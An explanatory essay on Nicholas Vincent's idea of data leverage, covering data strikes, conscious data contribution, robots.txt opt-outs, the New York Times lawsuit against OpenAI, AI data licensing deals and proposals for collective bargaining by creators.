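# Nicholas Vincent on data leverage in the generative AI era

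## What data leverage means and how Vincent applied it to ChatGPT

Data leverage is the power people gain over a company by reducing, stopping, redirecting or altering the data its products depend on. Nicholas Vincent and his colleagues developed the idea at Northwestern University, where he earned his doctorate in 2022. He is now an assistant professor of computing science at Simon Fraser University in Canada, and his staff page there lists human-computer interaction and responsible AI among his fields. He also writes a newsletter called Data Leverage, mostly about the generative AI products that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

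Data leverage depends on how companies build language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A model learns by repeatedly guessing the next word in an enormous body of text, while the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its guesses. No company employs enough writers to produce that much text, so developers take most of it from the web, including encyclopedia articles, news stories, forum answers, product reviews, and computer code. A finished model works without the original pages, so deleting a page does not change the model.

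Developers gather the text with crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages, save copies and follow the links to further pages. Some AI companies run their own, and many also use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation maintains. A website owner can ask crawlers to stay away by placing a text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site. Each entry names a crawler, or all crawlers, and lists the pages it should not visit. For example, the owner can name GPTBot, a crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, and disallow a single slash to ask it to keep out of the whole site.

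A robots.txt file is only a request, which a crawler's operator can ignore. It also has no effect on copies made earlier. Whoever runs the site controls the file, so a person who has written a thousand answers on a forum has no say in what it contains.

### How it differs from a boycott, and its three forms

In a March 2026 newsletter post, *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, Vincent presents data leverage as a "third avenue" for influencing large companies, besides no longer buying their products and voting for politicians who promise regulation. If a company's technology needs data that people generate, people can make the technology worse, or a rival's better, by changing what they supply.

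In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) distinguished data strikes from boycotts by the role a person plays. A boycotter is a consumer who stops spending money, while a data striker is more like a worker who stops working. Most boycotts of technology companies include a data strike, since someone who leaves YouTube also stops supplying views and comments, but people can also strike without boycotting. For example, a shopper can keep buying from an online retailer while browsing in private windows and never rating a product. People who cannot afford to give up a cheap service can therefore take part while still using it.

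Vincent said in Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* that "every customer of a tech company is in a sense an employee". The analogy with labour is loose because an employer notices a strike the same day, while a company may not notice missing data until it next trains a model, if it notices at all.

Vincent and his co-authors sorted the tactics into three kinds in their 2020 paper *Data Leverage*. In a data strike, members of a group withhold or delete data together to win concessions. Northwestern University's *What if we could check big tech* (2021) gives the example of people who install tracking blockers so that their browsing history cannot be used for product recommendations. *Data Leverage* points out that the effect of strikes involving deletion depends on whether regulators can make companies retrain or delete models already trained on the data.

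Conscious data contribution means giving data to a company's competitor to put pressure on that company. For example, someone might export their records with Google's Takeout tool and give them to a smaller firm. Many firms can use the same data at once, so the contributor does not have to leave the first company.

Data poisoning means altering data so that a model trained on it works less well. In an example from Northwestern University, a group of listeners play music they dislike to mislead a recommender system. Vincent is warier of this tactic than of the other two. He calls it "ethically and legally complicated" in the *Short Guide*, but notes that some kinds are lawful even where they break a site's terms of service.

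### What the early simulations found

Before ChatGPT, the evidence that data leverage could work came from simulations. The 2019 study of data strikes used a recommender system, the kind of software that suggests films on a streaming site. Vincent and colleagues took a public set of one million star ratings by 6,040 users, removed the ratings of a random share of users, and retrained the system. Then they measured "surfaced hits", the share of well-liked films that the system picked out. For example, if a user had given four stars or more to eight of the films held back for testing, the researchers counted how many of those eight were among the system's top eight picks from that user's test films. With everyone's data, the system found 77.4% of well-liked films.

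A strike by 30% of users lowered that figure to 76.7%. A boycott by 30%, in which the users left altogether and so produced no hits, lowered it to 53.9%. The strike had a much smaller effect, but the researchers pointed out that personalisation adds very little on this measure. A system that simply ranks films by average rating scores only 1.4 points below the full one, so the strike wiped out about half of the benefit of personalisation. At 37.5% participation, the system did no better than an algorithm from 1999. Whether a company would care about such a loss depends on its effect on revenue, for which the researchers had to borrow industry figures, such as an estimate that personalisation was worth $1 billion to Netflix.

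Strikes did less damage in a dataset 20 times larger. A 30% strike removed 37.0% of the benefit of personalisation there, compared with 50.2% in the smaller dataset. Most of the damage fell on the strikers themselves, who got generic lists because the system no longer had data on their tastes. Users who did not strike lost only 4.2% of the benefit in the large dataset, compared with 25.4% in the small one. Groups with distinctive tastes could do more harm to recommendations for similar users. When half of the women in the data went on strike, the hit rate for the remaining women fell by 0.38%, about four times the fall for men.

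Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage*, tried the opposite approach, helping a rival. They imagined a "Large Co." with all the data and a "Small Co." with almost none, and simulated what happened as users gave their data to the second. There were four tasks: predicting film ratings, predicting what Pinterest users would click on, classifying images, and spotting toxic comments. To compare them, the researchers used a ratio:

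(Small Co.'s performance − baseline) ÷ (Large Co.'s performance − baseline)

The baseline is roughly what a system achieves with almost no data, so a score of 0.8 means that Small Co. has closed 80% of the gap. Contributions from 5% of users were enough for a score of 0.5 on all four tasks, and contributions from 20% were enough for at least 0.8. Because machine learning has diminishing returns, a small contribution of data helps a newcomer far more than deleting the same amount hurts an incumbent that already has plenty. Adding a strike against Large Co. at 30% participation raised the score by no more than 0.05.

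The ratio makes some of these results look stronger than they are. On the toxic-comment task, a model with 1% of the data already scored about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which left little room for improvement. On the two recommendation tasks, Small Co. served its contributors well, but users without a history still got generic suggestions. The tactic also works only if a competitor exists.

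These percentages can't be assumed to hold for language models. In the recommender study, much of the harm came from strikers withholding their own histories, but a chatbot can answer a question about tax law without knowing anything about the person asking. The simulations also assumed that the company deletes the strikers' data and retrains, which the developer of a language model may never do. Strikes weakened as the film dataset grew, and web text is vastly larger and more repetitive than any set of film ratings. Vincent and Hecht warned that a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might always be too expensive to study by repeated retraining.

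Vincent has since conceded the point about size. In the *Short Guide*, he gives a hypothetical example in which one person's data might raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% in a dataset of ten people, but might add only 0.001 points in a dataset of ten million. He still thinks small groups can matter where data are scarce, but the simulations tested a different claim.

### The WIRED op-ed of January 2023

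Less than two months after ChatGPT appeared, Vincent and Hanlin Li, a fellow researcher on data and labour, published a WIRED op-ed titled *ChatGPT Stole Your Work. So What Are You Going to Do?* In it, they applied data leverage to generative AI for a general audience.

Vincent and Li based their argument on the claim that ChatGPT and similar systems would not exist without the content that people had put online, mostly without pay and without knowing what companies would do with it. Few people in the field would dispute this, but it shows less than it seems to, because a company can depend on the web as a whole without depending on any one writer or newspaper.

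Their next premise was that the dependence continues. Events happen, facts go out of date and restaurants open, so a system that stops receiving new material will fail at many of the things people want from it. The op-ed's argument relies heavily on this premise. Companies had already copied the old web and nobody could strike retroactively, but creators still have something to withhold if models need a steady supply of new material.

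From there, Vincent and Li concluded that creators can push companies to pay for new data by refusing to hand it over for free. This holds only if enough creators act together and companies cannot take the material anyway or get an equivalent elsewhere. Most of the op-ed's proposals aim to create those conditions, and they fall under four avenues.

Direct action came first because people could start at once. Website owners could use robots.txt to turn crawlers away, and large sites such as Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and Reddit could go further by cutting off network traffic and access to their data interfaces. Vincent and Li urged media companies to consider similar restrictions, and The New York Times began blocking OpenAI's crawler later that year. Individuals could use the opt-outs that some AI developers had begun to offer. BigCode, an open research project, had a form that programmers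 could use to remove their code from its training data. Vincent and Li thought public anger had some effect too, since Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, had agreed to honour artists' opt-out requests after an outcry.

They wanted lawmakers to state that commercial training without the owner's consent is not fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. US courts have since begun to rule on the question. They also proposed laws that would make companies retrain models without material taken against its owners' wishes, and "data dividends" that would share AI revenue. Finally, they called for public support for data collectives, organisations that pool many creators' data and negotiate its use on their behalf.

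People could bring copyright claims in court, but they also had other legal options. LinkedIn had used its terms of use and contract law against a company that scraped its site. Volunteers who did unpaid work for internet companies had sometimes sued under labour law and won settlements. Communities could also adopt new licences that set terms for AI training.

Market action meant customer demand. Vincent and Li expected companies to supply models whose developers had creators' consent and paid them if governments, institutions and individuals insisted on it. Lawsuits against businesses that merely use AI systems would strengthen this demand by making other models risky to buy.

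The op-ed also argued that much of this pressure would help AI companies in the long run. If people get their answers from ChatGPT and stop posting on Reddit, ChatGPT loses a source of training data, a problem Vincent had already written about as the paradox of reuse. The argument is plausible for the industry as a whole, but a single company has less reason to act, because paying to keep Reddit healthy also benefits competitors that don't pay.

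### From credit to bargaining

Vincent's first concern was credit. In September 2020, in the earliest post in the archive of his newsletter, the *Data Leverage Blog*, he argued that OpenAI should not get all the praise for GPT-3 when millions of people had written the text behind it. Four days after ChatGPT's release, he told readers that they deserved credit for its good parts. Later that December, he made "the case for talking in terms of leverage" in a post about AI art. Through 2023, he looked for signs of leverage in the news: the Hollywood writers' strike, new restrictions at Reddit and Stack Overflow, and The New York Times's decision to withdraw its content, which he called a data strike.

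By 2025 Vincent had turned to who would do the negotiating. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition drives the price of information towards zero because copying it costs almost nothing, and that a lone seller can do little about this. They propose that trusted organisations bargain with AI developers on behalf of large groups of journalists, researchers, artists and others, over payment, how companies may use the data and what they must report. Sellers who agree on terms together may break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues ask regulators for an explicit exemption and suggest that this legal obstacle may be the most basic one. The 2023 op-ed had called for data collectives as one measure among many, but the 2025 proposal depends on them, and they are harder to set up than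 measures a website owner can take alone by editing a text file.

Vincent's case for why AI companies should welcome this also changed, and now appeals more to their self-interest than his earlier argument about the health of Reddit did. In a November 2025 post, *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit*, he argued that these companies sell text and images much as authors do, and that rivals can copy a model's outputs to train cheaper competitors. He therefore thinks most of them would gain from clear "Data Rules", his name for the laws, norms and market designs that govern how information is shared, sold and used for AI.

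He still saw a role for direct action. He wrote the *Short Guide* during a public row over AI companies' dealings with the US government, when the organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI, claimed 1.5 million participants. He declined to endorse a campaign for or against any company. He advised users to prepare by opting out of training by default, exporting valuable chats, and switching between AI products often enough that leaving one stays easy. He also suggested they consider publishing less on the open web until the rules are clearer. He argued that chatbots are easier to leave than social networks because most of what a user would want to take with them is plain text.

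His posts from April 2026 are more technical. According to *Long Posts*, the index on his website, one of them proposes shared records that would connect training data and the work of evaluating models to an AI system's outputs. Since early 2025 he had been interested in evaluation data, which developers use to measure how well a model works, as a source of bargaining power. Millions of people contribute to the training text of a general-purpose model, but he suggests that a specialised field may have only ten people who can reliably tell whether the model's answers are right.

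## Opt-outs, robots.txt and what withholding data achieves

In August 2023, The New York Times added GPTBot to its robots.txt file, asking OpenAI's crawler to stay off its site. Earlier that month, it had changed its terms of service to forbid AI training on its content, as Popular Science reported in *The New York Times is the latest to go to battle against AI scrapers*. Jones (2023) reports in *Major media organizations are putting up “do not enter” signs for ChatGPT* that CNN, Reuters and the Chicago Tribune also blocked the crawler.

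Vincent wrote about the block that week in a newsletter post, *A Harbinger of the Future of Content?* (2023), and described the Times as "gearing up for a data strike". The newspaper was negotiating with OpenAI, and anonymous employees had said that it might sue. Vincent saw the block and the threatened lawsuit as parts of one strategy, in which robots.txt would withhold future articles and a court might make OpenAI remove past ones. He thought the Times had in effect been working for AI companies and was now withdrawing that work to get better terms.

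The label is not quite accurate, because Vincent wrote in the same post that withholding data only works when creators act collectively, but the Times was negotiating for itself.

### Reasons to opt out, and reasons not to

The Times worried mainly about competition, because a model trained on more of a newspaper's writing can imitate it better, giving readers less reason to visit the newspaper. Vincent thought this should concern even people who dislike treating data as property. He said training also creates a privacy risk, since models sometimes reproduce their training material exactly, including photographs of people's faces.

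He also gave reasons for people to keep their data in training sets. A model that has learned nothing about someone's field will be of little use to them, and a newspaper that embraces AI might out-compete one that refuses. If a whole group were missing from the training data, models would make more mistakes about that group. Vincent imagined a language model that had never seen data about any country except the United States. He concluded that a good dataset would follow each person's wish to be included or left out.

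On 28 September 2023 he published a follow-up, *Will the New York Times Data Strike Have a Large Impact on ChatGPT?* Its subtitle in the *Data Leverage Blog* archive describes it as an attempt to begin to work out how such opt-outs will affect language models. OpenAI gave its own answer a few months later, after the Times sued it.

### From the block to the courtroom

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023. It sought billions of dollars in damages and the destruction of models and training data that contained its work, according to its own report, quoted in Stratechery's *The New York Times’ AI Opportunity*. One exhibit, *One Hundred Examples of GPT-4 Memorizing Content from The New York Times* (2023), contains examples in which GPT-4 received a short passage from the beginning of an article and continued with a long stretch of the original, word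 for word. The first example is an article from 2012, which blocking crawlers in 2023 could not have kept out of the model.

OpenAI replied that news is a tiny part of its training data and that any single source, including the Times, is "not significant for the model's intended learning". The Times's lead counsel answered that the companies wanted to "free-ride" on the newspaper's journalism to build substitutes for it (Fortune, 2024).

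OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying that the Times mattered little. But it also said that their failed negotiations, which it described as going well until 19 December, concerned "real-time display with attribution in ChatGPT". OpenAI was offering a deal for retrieval data, which a model looks up while answering, and retrieving current news requires access to new articles. A publisher that withholds them can therefore make a chatbot worse at reporting the news, even if the loss has no measurable effect on the next round of training.

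The case has moved slowly. In spring 2025, the judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. That June, the Times and other news outlets were still disputing how OpenAI should sample ChatGPT logs for evidence of infringement (MLex, *News outlets say OpenAI's US data-sampling proposal is too narrow*, 2025). A year later, in a speech on why and how news publishers should fight AI platforms, the newspaper's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, accused AI companies of building "replacement products" from journalists' work.

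In May 2025 the Times agreed to license its articles to Amazon for use in products such as the Alexa assistant and for training Amazon's models, for $20 million to $25 million a year according to The Wall Street Journal. Amazon made a real concession, but it was not the developer whose crawler the Times had blocked first. It is also hard to say how much robots.txt contributed to the deal, since the Times had already shown it would sue.

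### How many sites block, and which crawlers obey

Many other publishers have followed the Times. In 2024 Shayne Longpre of the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data, described "a rapid decline in consent to use data across the web", in a comment quoted by MIT News. More recently PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported on a study in which about 80% of top news publishers used robots.txt to block language-model crawlers. Those publishers are large companies with lawyers and technical staff, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the web.

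The same study suggests that blocking AI crawlers can reduce a publisher's traffic. The researchers compared changes in traffic at publishers that had blocked the crawlers with changes at publishers that had not yet done so. Large publishers lost about 23% of their traffic after blocking, while mid-sized ones gained. Some of the lost visits were by bots, but human visits also fell. A plausible explanation is that chatbots stop citing sites they cannot read, so readers go to competitors instead. However, publishers chose when to block, and those already expecting trouble may have chosen differently from the rest. The result still gives some support to Vincent's 2023 warning that organisations that opt out might not win in the long run.

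AI crawlers do not always obey robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI crawlers, found that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in this finding, and so does Cloudflare, which sells blocking tools and also found evidence of noncompliance. In August 2025, Cloudflare set up new websites that nobody had linked to and disallowed all crawlers. When it asked the AI search engine Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity returned details of their contents. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was using crawlers disguised as ordinary browsers, which Perplexity disputed.

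Even when crawlers obey robots.txt, site owners can use it only to say whether a bot may visit, not what its operator may do with the pages, as Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* points out. An owner who would accept a link in a chatbot's answer but refuse training can express that choice only if the company uses a separate crawler for each. OpenAI does, but the owner has to know the names of both.

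### Copies that a block does not reach

A publisher's articles can also end up in a training set through someone else's copy, even if the publisher blocks OpenAI. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the free web archive Common Crawl holds millions of articles from the Times, The Economist, The Wall Street Journal and other publications that charge for access. Many news sites send the whole article to a visitor's browser, then run code that hides the text if the visitor has no subscription. Common Crawl's scraper never runs that code, so it saves the full article.

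Publishers have tried to have these copies deleted. Digital Content Next, a trade group whose members include the Times, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting members' work and delete what it had. According to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*, the group's lawyers said that Common Crawl had sometimes told publishers it was complying and only later raised technical difficulties. In April 2026 another trade group, the News/Media Alliance, wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers that had opted out, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. It asked the archive to honour requests to remove material collected from dozens of their websites, as Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported.

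Even if Common Crawl deleted every article tomorrow, developers would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

### Zuckerberg's objection and the arithmetic of groups

In September 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Verge that creators and publishers tend to overestimate the value of their specific content to AI. He said that if they objected, Meta would leave their work out and the outcome would hardly change.

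Vincent accepted much of this in a newsletter post that month, *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no value*. The claim concerns leave-one-out influence, the change in a model's score when one contributor's data is removed from training. Retraining a large model to measure one blogger's influence would be prohibitively expensive, so researchers usually estimate it. Vincent thought most individuals and small organisations would have close to zero influence on the benchmarks Meta cares about. A person paid on that basis would get very little, and a badly designed scheme might give most people 50 cents and a few people a windfall.

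His objection was to an unstated assumption. The work of most creators is too small to matter, he argued, only "if we assume these creators are never able to coordinate". An invented example shows why this changes the arithmetic. Suppose that only two websites, A and B, report that a certain bridge is closed, and that a model can answer a question about the bridge if it has trained on either site. Score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0:

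| Sites in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing A leaves the score at 1, so A's leave-one-out influence is 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of B. Removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0, so their joint influence is 1, even though their individual influences add up to 0. If each site negotiates alone, the developer can truthfully tell it that losing its article would not lower the score.

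The example also shows that a coalition is easily undermined. If a third site copies the story, the score stays at 1 even when A and B both leave. Web archives, news agencies and people who summarise articles on forums all have the same effect, so a coalition needs to control nearly every source of a fact before the developer notices that the coalition has left.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compares models trained on web data that respects crawling opt-outs with models trained on data that ignores them. The models were fairly small, with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Honouring all the opt-outs in force in January 2025 made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge. This weakens the case for data strikes more than Zuckerberg's remark does, because the experiment removed all the opted-out data at once, and the remaining web data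 still made up for it. Larger models can memorise more rare facts and might lose more when data is withheld. Performance did fall in specialised areas, with models doing worse on biomedical questions when the training data left out major publishers.

Zuckerberg's threat to walk away is credible too. Vincent noted that Meta had responded to news organisations' demands in Canada and Australia by banning news from its platforms. Laws in both countries were meant to help publishers bargain. He still thought organising was feasible, partly because joining an online group might take one click. But members can leave just as easily when a developer offers them a separate deal.

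An expert witness for Meta made the same argument in court in 2025, in a copyright case brought by authors. The witness said that a single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06% on standard benchmarks, a difference no larger than noise. Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher, cautioned that such a figure depends on the size of the model, the length of training, the choice of benchmark and how much results vary between runs.

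Vincent agreed, and added that someone has to decide how to group the data before measuring its value. Testing one book at a time assumes that every author bargains alone. Crediting all the world's writers with 100% of a model's performance assumes perfect cooperation, which he thought equally unrealistic. He proposed measuring the value of data from whole companies, interest groups and economic sectors. An experiment can't determine which grouping is right, because that depends on who is able to organise. The 0.06% figure can't simply be multiplied by the number of books in a union's catalogue, because the books might duplicate each other or be the only good sources on their subject.

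### Evaluation data as a source of power

By March 2025 Vincent had come to doubt that training data was the best place to apply pressure. Its bargaining value depended on pending court decisions, regulation and unsettled technical questions, and he thought it would be hard to build a movement on something so volatile. In *Evaluation Data Leverage* he argued that evaluation data offered the most stable form of data leverage.

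His example was Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes long reports. To find out whether it does a day's expert work in ten minutes, someone has to compare its reports with those of experts. OpenAI had published three examples, which it said had saved 4, 5 and 2 hours of work. Vincent took 5 hours as the time an expert needs for one report and $200 an hour as the rate. English Wikipedia has almost seven million articles, so he used a tenth of that number, 700,000, as a rough stand-in for the range of human knowledge:

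700,000 reports × 5 hours × $200 = $700 million

Having two experts write each report, as a check, doubles the cost to $1.4 billion. Vincent thought a thorough measurement of how much experts disagree might cost tens of billions, enough at these rates to pay about 15 or more experts per report.

The estimate is deliberately rough and probably overstates what a developer needs. If experts mark each report as a pass or a fail, a random sample of about 2,400 is enough to estimate the pass rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. That would cost $2.4 million at Vincent's rates. Even separate samples for 100 fields would cost only $240 million, so the price of evaluation is unlikely to deter a large AI company.

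Vincent's stronger argument is that organised experts could make it practically impossible to measure AI in their field, because judging a medical answer, for example, requires an understanding of medicine. But a sample of 2,400 reports takes 12,000 hours, or about six people working full time for a year, so a developer would need to recruit only a small group to break a strike. Companies such as Mercor, Surge and Scale already find doctors, lawyers and chemists for AI developers. Experts will have the most power where their profession has few members, or where a professional body's approval matters as much as the answers.

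Vincent pointed out that nothing in a document marks it as evaluation data. A company can use the same medical report to train a model or to test it, so workers can bargain over evaluation only if they know what the company will do with their work. A company can avoid that bargaining by buying ordinary reports without explaining why. Vincent also noted that special handling makes evaluation data less useful, because developers want to test models on work as people normally do it. He expected workers' leverage over evaluation to rise and fall, peaking when a new kind of product comes out and nobody yet knows how good it is.

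The other difficulty is that most office workers have no rights over what they write for their employer and no union to bargain for them. Vincent expected large firms to monitor staff more closely and turn their normal work into tests for AI, and suspected that some firms already had detailed enough records to do so. In those workplaces, the employer has the leverage. He saw better prospects for organised professions such as medicine and law.

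He returned to the subject in an April 2026 Data Leverage post, which compares evaluation with how companies gathered their training text. They could scrape that text once without building a relationship with its writers, but test questions go stale, especially after they leak into training data, so developers need fresh questions and judgements from experts they can trust. He pointed to HealthBench, an OpenAI test scored with guides written by physicians, as a sign of where the industry is heading. He hoped that professional "guilds" would set standards and bargain over this work, though he admitted they could turn into cartels. He also allowed that coding and mathematics depend less on human judges, because software can check many of the answers.

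### Advice for chatbot users in 2026

Vincent's March 2026 guide, *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, applies this reasoning to people who use chatbots every day. Training sets have grown, so each person contributes a smaller share and a general strike now needs more participants. But companies are also using general-purpose models for many more specialised jobs, and each job creates what he calls a "niche bottleneck", where a few experts hold the useful data and can judge the results. He therefore recommends withholding or redirecting "long-tail data", meaning material that few other people could supply.

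Most users have no such material, and he mainly advises them to keep their options open. He suggests opting out of training, making it easy to leave a product, and using models through an intermediary, such as OpenRouter or DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, to keep more control over usage data. People who worry about exposing the files on their computer might prefer using a model through a web page to using a coding agent, which reads and edits those files directly. Anyone who still wants to publish openly could choose a more restrictive licence. He would opt in to training only in return for a direct benefit, or if companies became much more open about how they use the data and accepted limits on uses such as mass surveillance.

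Vincent's account of leave-one-out influence implies that one person who changes a privacy setting will have no noticeable effect on a model. He still recommends doing it because it takes almost no effort and keeps data in reserve for a later campaign. He also expects AI to make campaigns easier to run, and thinks a capable assistant could help its user export whatever a company's "memory" feature has stored about them. This is sensible advice for an individual, but the withheld data only becomes leverage if somebody organises the people withholding it and tells the company what they want.

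AI companies can also try to do without these people by licensing data or by training on synthetic data, which is generated by models. Vincent accepts that they will, but argues in a footnote that this "just pushes leverage toward scarce data". His argument is convincing for a medical publisher whose missing data makes a model worse, and for specialists whose judgement no program can yet replace. It is much less convincing for someone who writes ordinary forum posts, because a developer that can license a large archive or generate similar text has little reason to negotiate with them.

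## Licensing deals and collective bargaining with AI developers

Many publishers have sold AI developers access to their work instead of withholding it. In *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit*, Vincent describes these deals as "early versions" of what he wants. His examples include OpenAI's partnership with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, and Stack Overflow's agreements with AI companies. In both cases one organisation negotiates over the work of many people, as a data collective would, but the writers and forum users have no vote on the terms.

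Vincent also warns that a publisher can lose more revenue from reduced traffic than it earns in licensing fees. When a chatbot summarises an article, fewer readers open the original, and the publisher sells less advertising. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes publishers losing readers and advertising revenue while language models use their content to answer questions.

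Some of those readers would leave even if the publisher refused to sign, because a chatbot can summarise a competitor's article instead. Suppose a newspaper earns $10 million from a deal and loses $15 million as readers leave. If it would have lost $12 million without the deal, signing cost it $3 million and left it $7 million better off. But the publisher can't observe what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

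### Who gets the money

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examines who bought the data, what they paid and whether creators received a share in 73 publicly disclosed data deals. News accounted for 26 of the deals, more than any other category, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24. As of 2024, Google's deal with Reddit was worth a reported $60 million a year, and OpenAI's with News Corp about $250 million over five years.

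Only 16 of the 73 deals had a public price. Those prices totaled $677.3 million, counting the lower figure where a source gave a range. Six deals mentioned a share for creators, but only one had a public amount, $2,500. Jia and colleagues conclude that documented royalties round to zero.

Secrecy explains part of that result, since the other five revenue-sharing deals may have paid creators sums that nobody published. A newspaper can also spend a licensing fee on its newsroom, which would not show up as a royalty. The sample leans towards large, English-language and American deals. Even so, 67 of the 73 deals mentioned no share for creators. Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 but paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote its posts.

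### Writers as unwilling strikebreakers

One employer's deal can also weaken writers at other companies. In November 2024, while technology staff at The New York Times were on strike, Perplexity's chief executive offered to replace their labour. Vincent responded in a newsletter post, *Perplexity CEO's Interaction with Striking New York Times Workers*.

Vincent imagines a company called Uncertainty AI that wants to break a strike at The New York Times but also wants to look fair. It builds a "No NYT Model", trained without any Times articles, and offers it as a substitute for the strikers. Vincent thinks the model would work well because it could learn to write news from The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and even novels about journalists. A Post reporter who supports the strike would be helping to defeat it. Vincent calls this being "conscripted into scabbing", and it can happen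 because the reporter once posted something online or an employer signed a deal.

The example loosely fits the real dispute. The strikers built and ran the newspaper's software, so the unwilling strikebreakers would have been programmers whose code had trained the models. But the worry applies equally to them.

Vincent doesn't conclude that companies should stop building such systems. He thinks good translation software, for example, could bring enormous benefits. But he wants its supporters to admit that it harms people who spent years training as translators, and to consider how to make up for that harm. In the short term, he asks for better ways to get people's consent. A deal between two companies doesn't provide that consent, which is one reason he wants creators to have their own representatives.

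### The argument for collective bargaining

Vincent and colleagues base their 2025 position paper on a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A report might cost $100,000 to research and almost nothing to copy. Once several sellers have copies, they undercut one another until the price is close to zero, and whoever funded the research can't recover the $100,000. Societies have dealt with this by restricting competition, as when copyright and patents give creators a temporary monopoly or companies keep secrets. They have also paid for information in other ways, such as government funding for research.

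Some information also kept its value because it was hard to use. Finding the one important result in fifty technical papers took an expert, who could charge for the work. Vincent and colleagues argue that AI removes much of this difficulty. AI also weakens copyright, because copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, and a model can restate those facts in seconds. Creators then have to rely more on secrecy, public funding or market power, which freelance journalists mostly lack.

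Vincent and colleagues also argue that if everyone can analyse public information equally well, the advantage goes to those with enough money to act on it. For example, thousands of people might learn from a public dataset that a new battery material looks promising, but only a few companies could afford to build the factory. Their profits would let them exploit the next discovery too. The paper calls the extreme outcome a "capital singularity", in which one or a few actors hold most of the money, information and market power.

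This last step has the weakest support. The paper acknowledges that economists have not settled whether larger pools of capital earn higher returns. It predicts that AI will make larger pools earn more, but offers no data or formal model. Cheap AI analysis could also help small firms that could never afford analysts. The case for paying creators does not depend on this prediction, because the problem of copying is enough to explain why a lone seller gets so little.

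The paper's proposed remedy is for representatives of many creators to hold information and release it on negotiated terms, so that it is neither one company's secret nor free for anyone to take. The paper asks AI safety advocates to fund and promote this plan. It argues that a company willing to neglect safety can grow faster, so a race for dominance tends to reward careless companies. It also argues that outsiders need private information to test powerful AI systems, since a test is of little use if the system has already seen the answers. The testing argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the prediction about capital.

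Vincent and colleagues consider two alternatives. They doubt that regulation alone would work, because AI companies have political influence, rules adapt slowly, and governments struggle to coordinate across borders. They also doubt that freely available models would spread power widely enough, because the best private models may stay ahead and profiting from the open ones may take a lot of capital.

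Their own plan needs governments too, because it depends on an antitrust exemption. They ask the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice for a "safe harbor" for joint ventures of this kind. They add that US states may be able to protect collectives through Parker immunity, a doctrine that shields some conduct from federal antitrust law when a state authorises it. An exemption is a smaller request than comprehensive regulation, but AI companies could use the same political influence to oppose it. They also admit in a footnote that organised creators could form a harmful cartel of their own.

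### Whether supplying data is work

The term "collective bargaining" comes from labour relations. The comparison between data and labour has practical consequences because US antitrust law exempts unions of employees, but generally treats freelancers and website owners as businesses, which are not allowed to agree on prices with each other.

Kim and Vincent, in *Are We Horses?* (2026), ask whether people who use online platforms are like horses that leave manure behind or like workers who help create value. They suggest that scrolling, clicking and solving CAPTCHAs can be a "thin form of labor". They focus less on who owns the resulting data than on whether the platforms' terms are fair. They do not offer a final theory, but they expect data unions and data strikes to give users "modest forms of bargaining power".

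Vincent made a bolder claim than the paper does in the university announcement, Miller's *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, saying that people acting together could become "a collective force that can reshape the digital economy". So far, the evidence from data strikes fits the paper's cautious wording better.

Another paper, *Is Data Labor?*, distinguishes two ideas of work. In the everyday sense, work takes effort and deserves thanks and pay, and scrolling through videos hardly qualifies. The second idea comes from labour law, which exists partly to protect people who bargain from a weak position. Platform users are in a similar position, which supports giving them some of the protections that workers have, even when their activity isn't work in the everyday sense.

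The comparison also fits some people better than others. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) lists six ways kinds of data work differ, including how replaceable the contributor is and how much the activity overlaps with their livelihood. A reporter whose articles train a model that writes news could lose their income to it. Someone who clicks on a film recommendation risks much less and is easy to replace, because millions of other people can supply the same click.

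### How a data collective would work

In *Almost Everybody*, Vincent sketches how collective bargaining could work. Creators such as writers and artists would first pool their data by joining a data collective, which might be a cooperative, a non-profit organisation or an offshoot of a union. The collective would keep a register of its members' data. Vincent wants joining to be easier than signing up for most apps. He leaves open how large a collective should be, since a small one has no leverage and a very large one might become unwieldy or overcharge.

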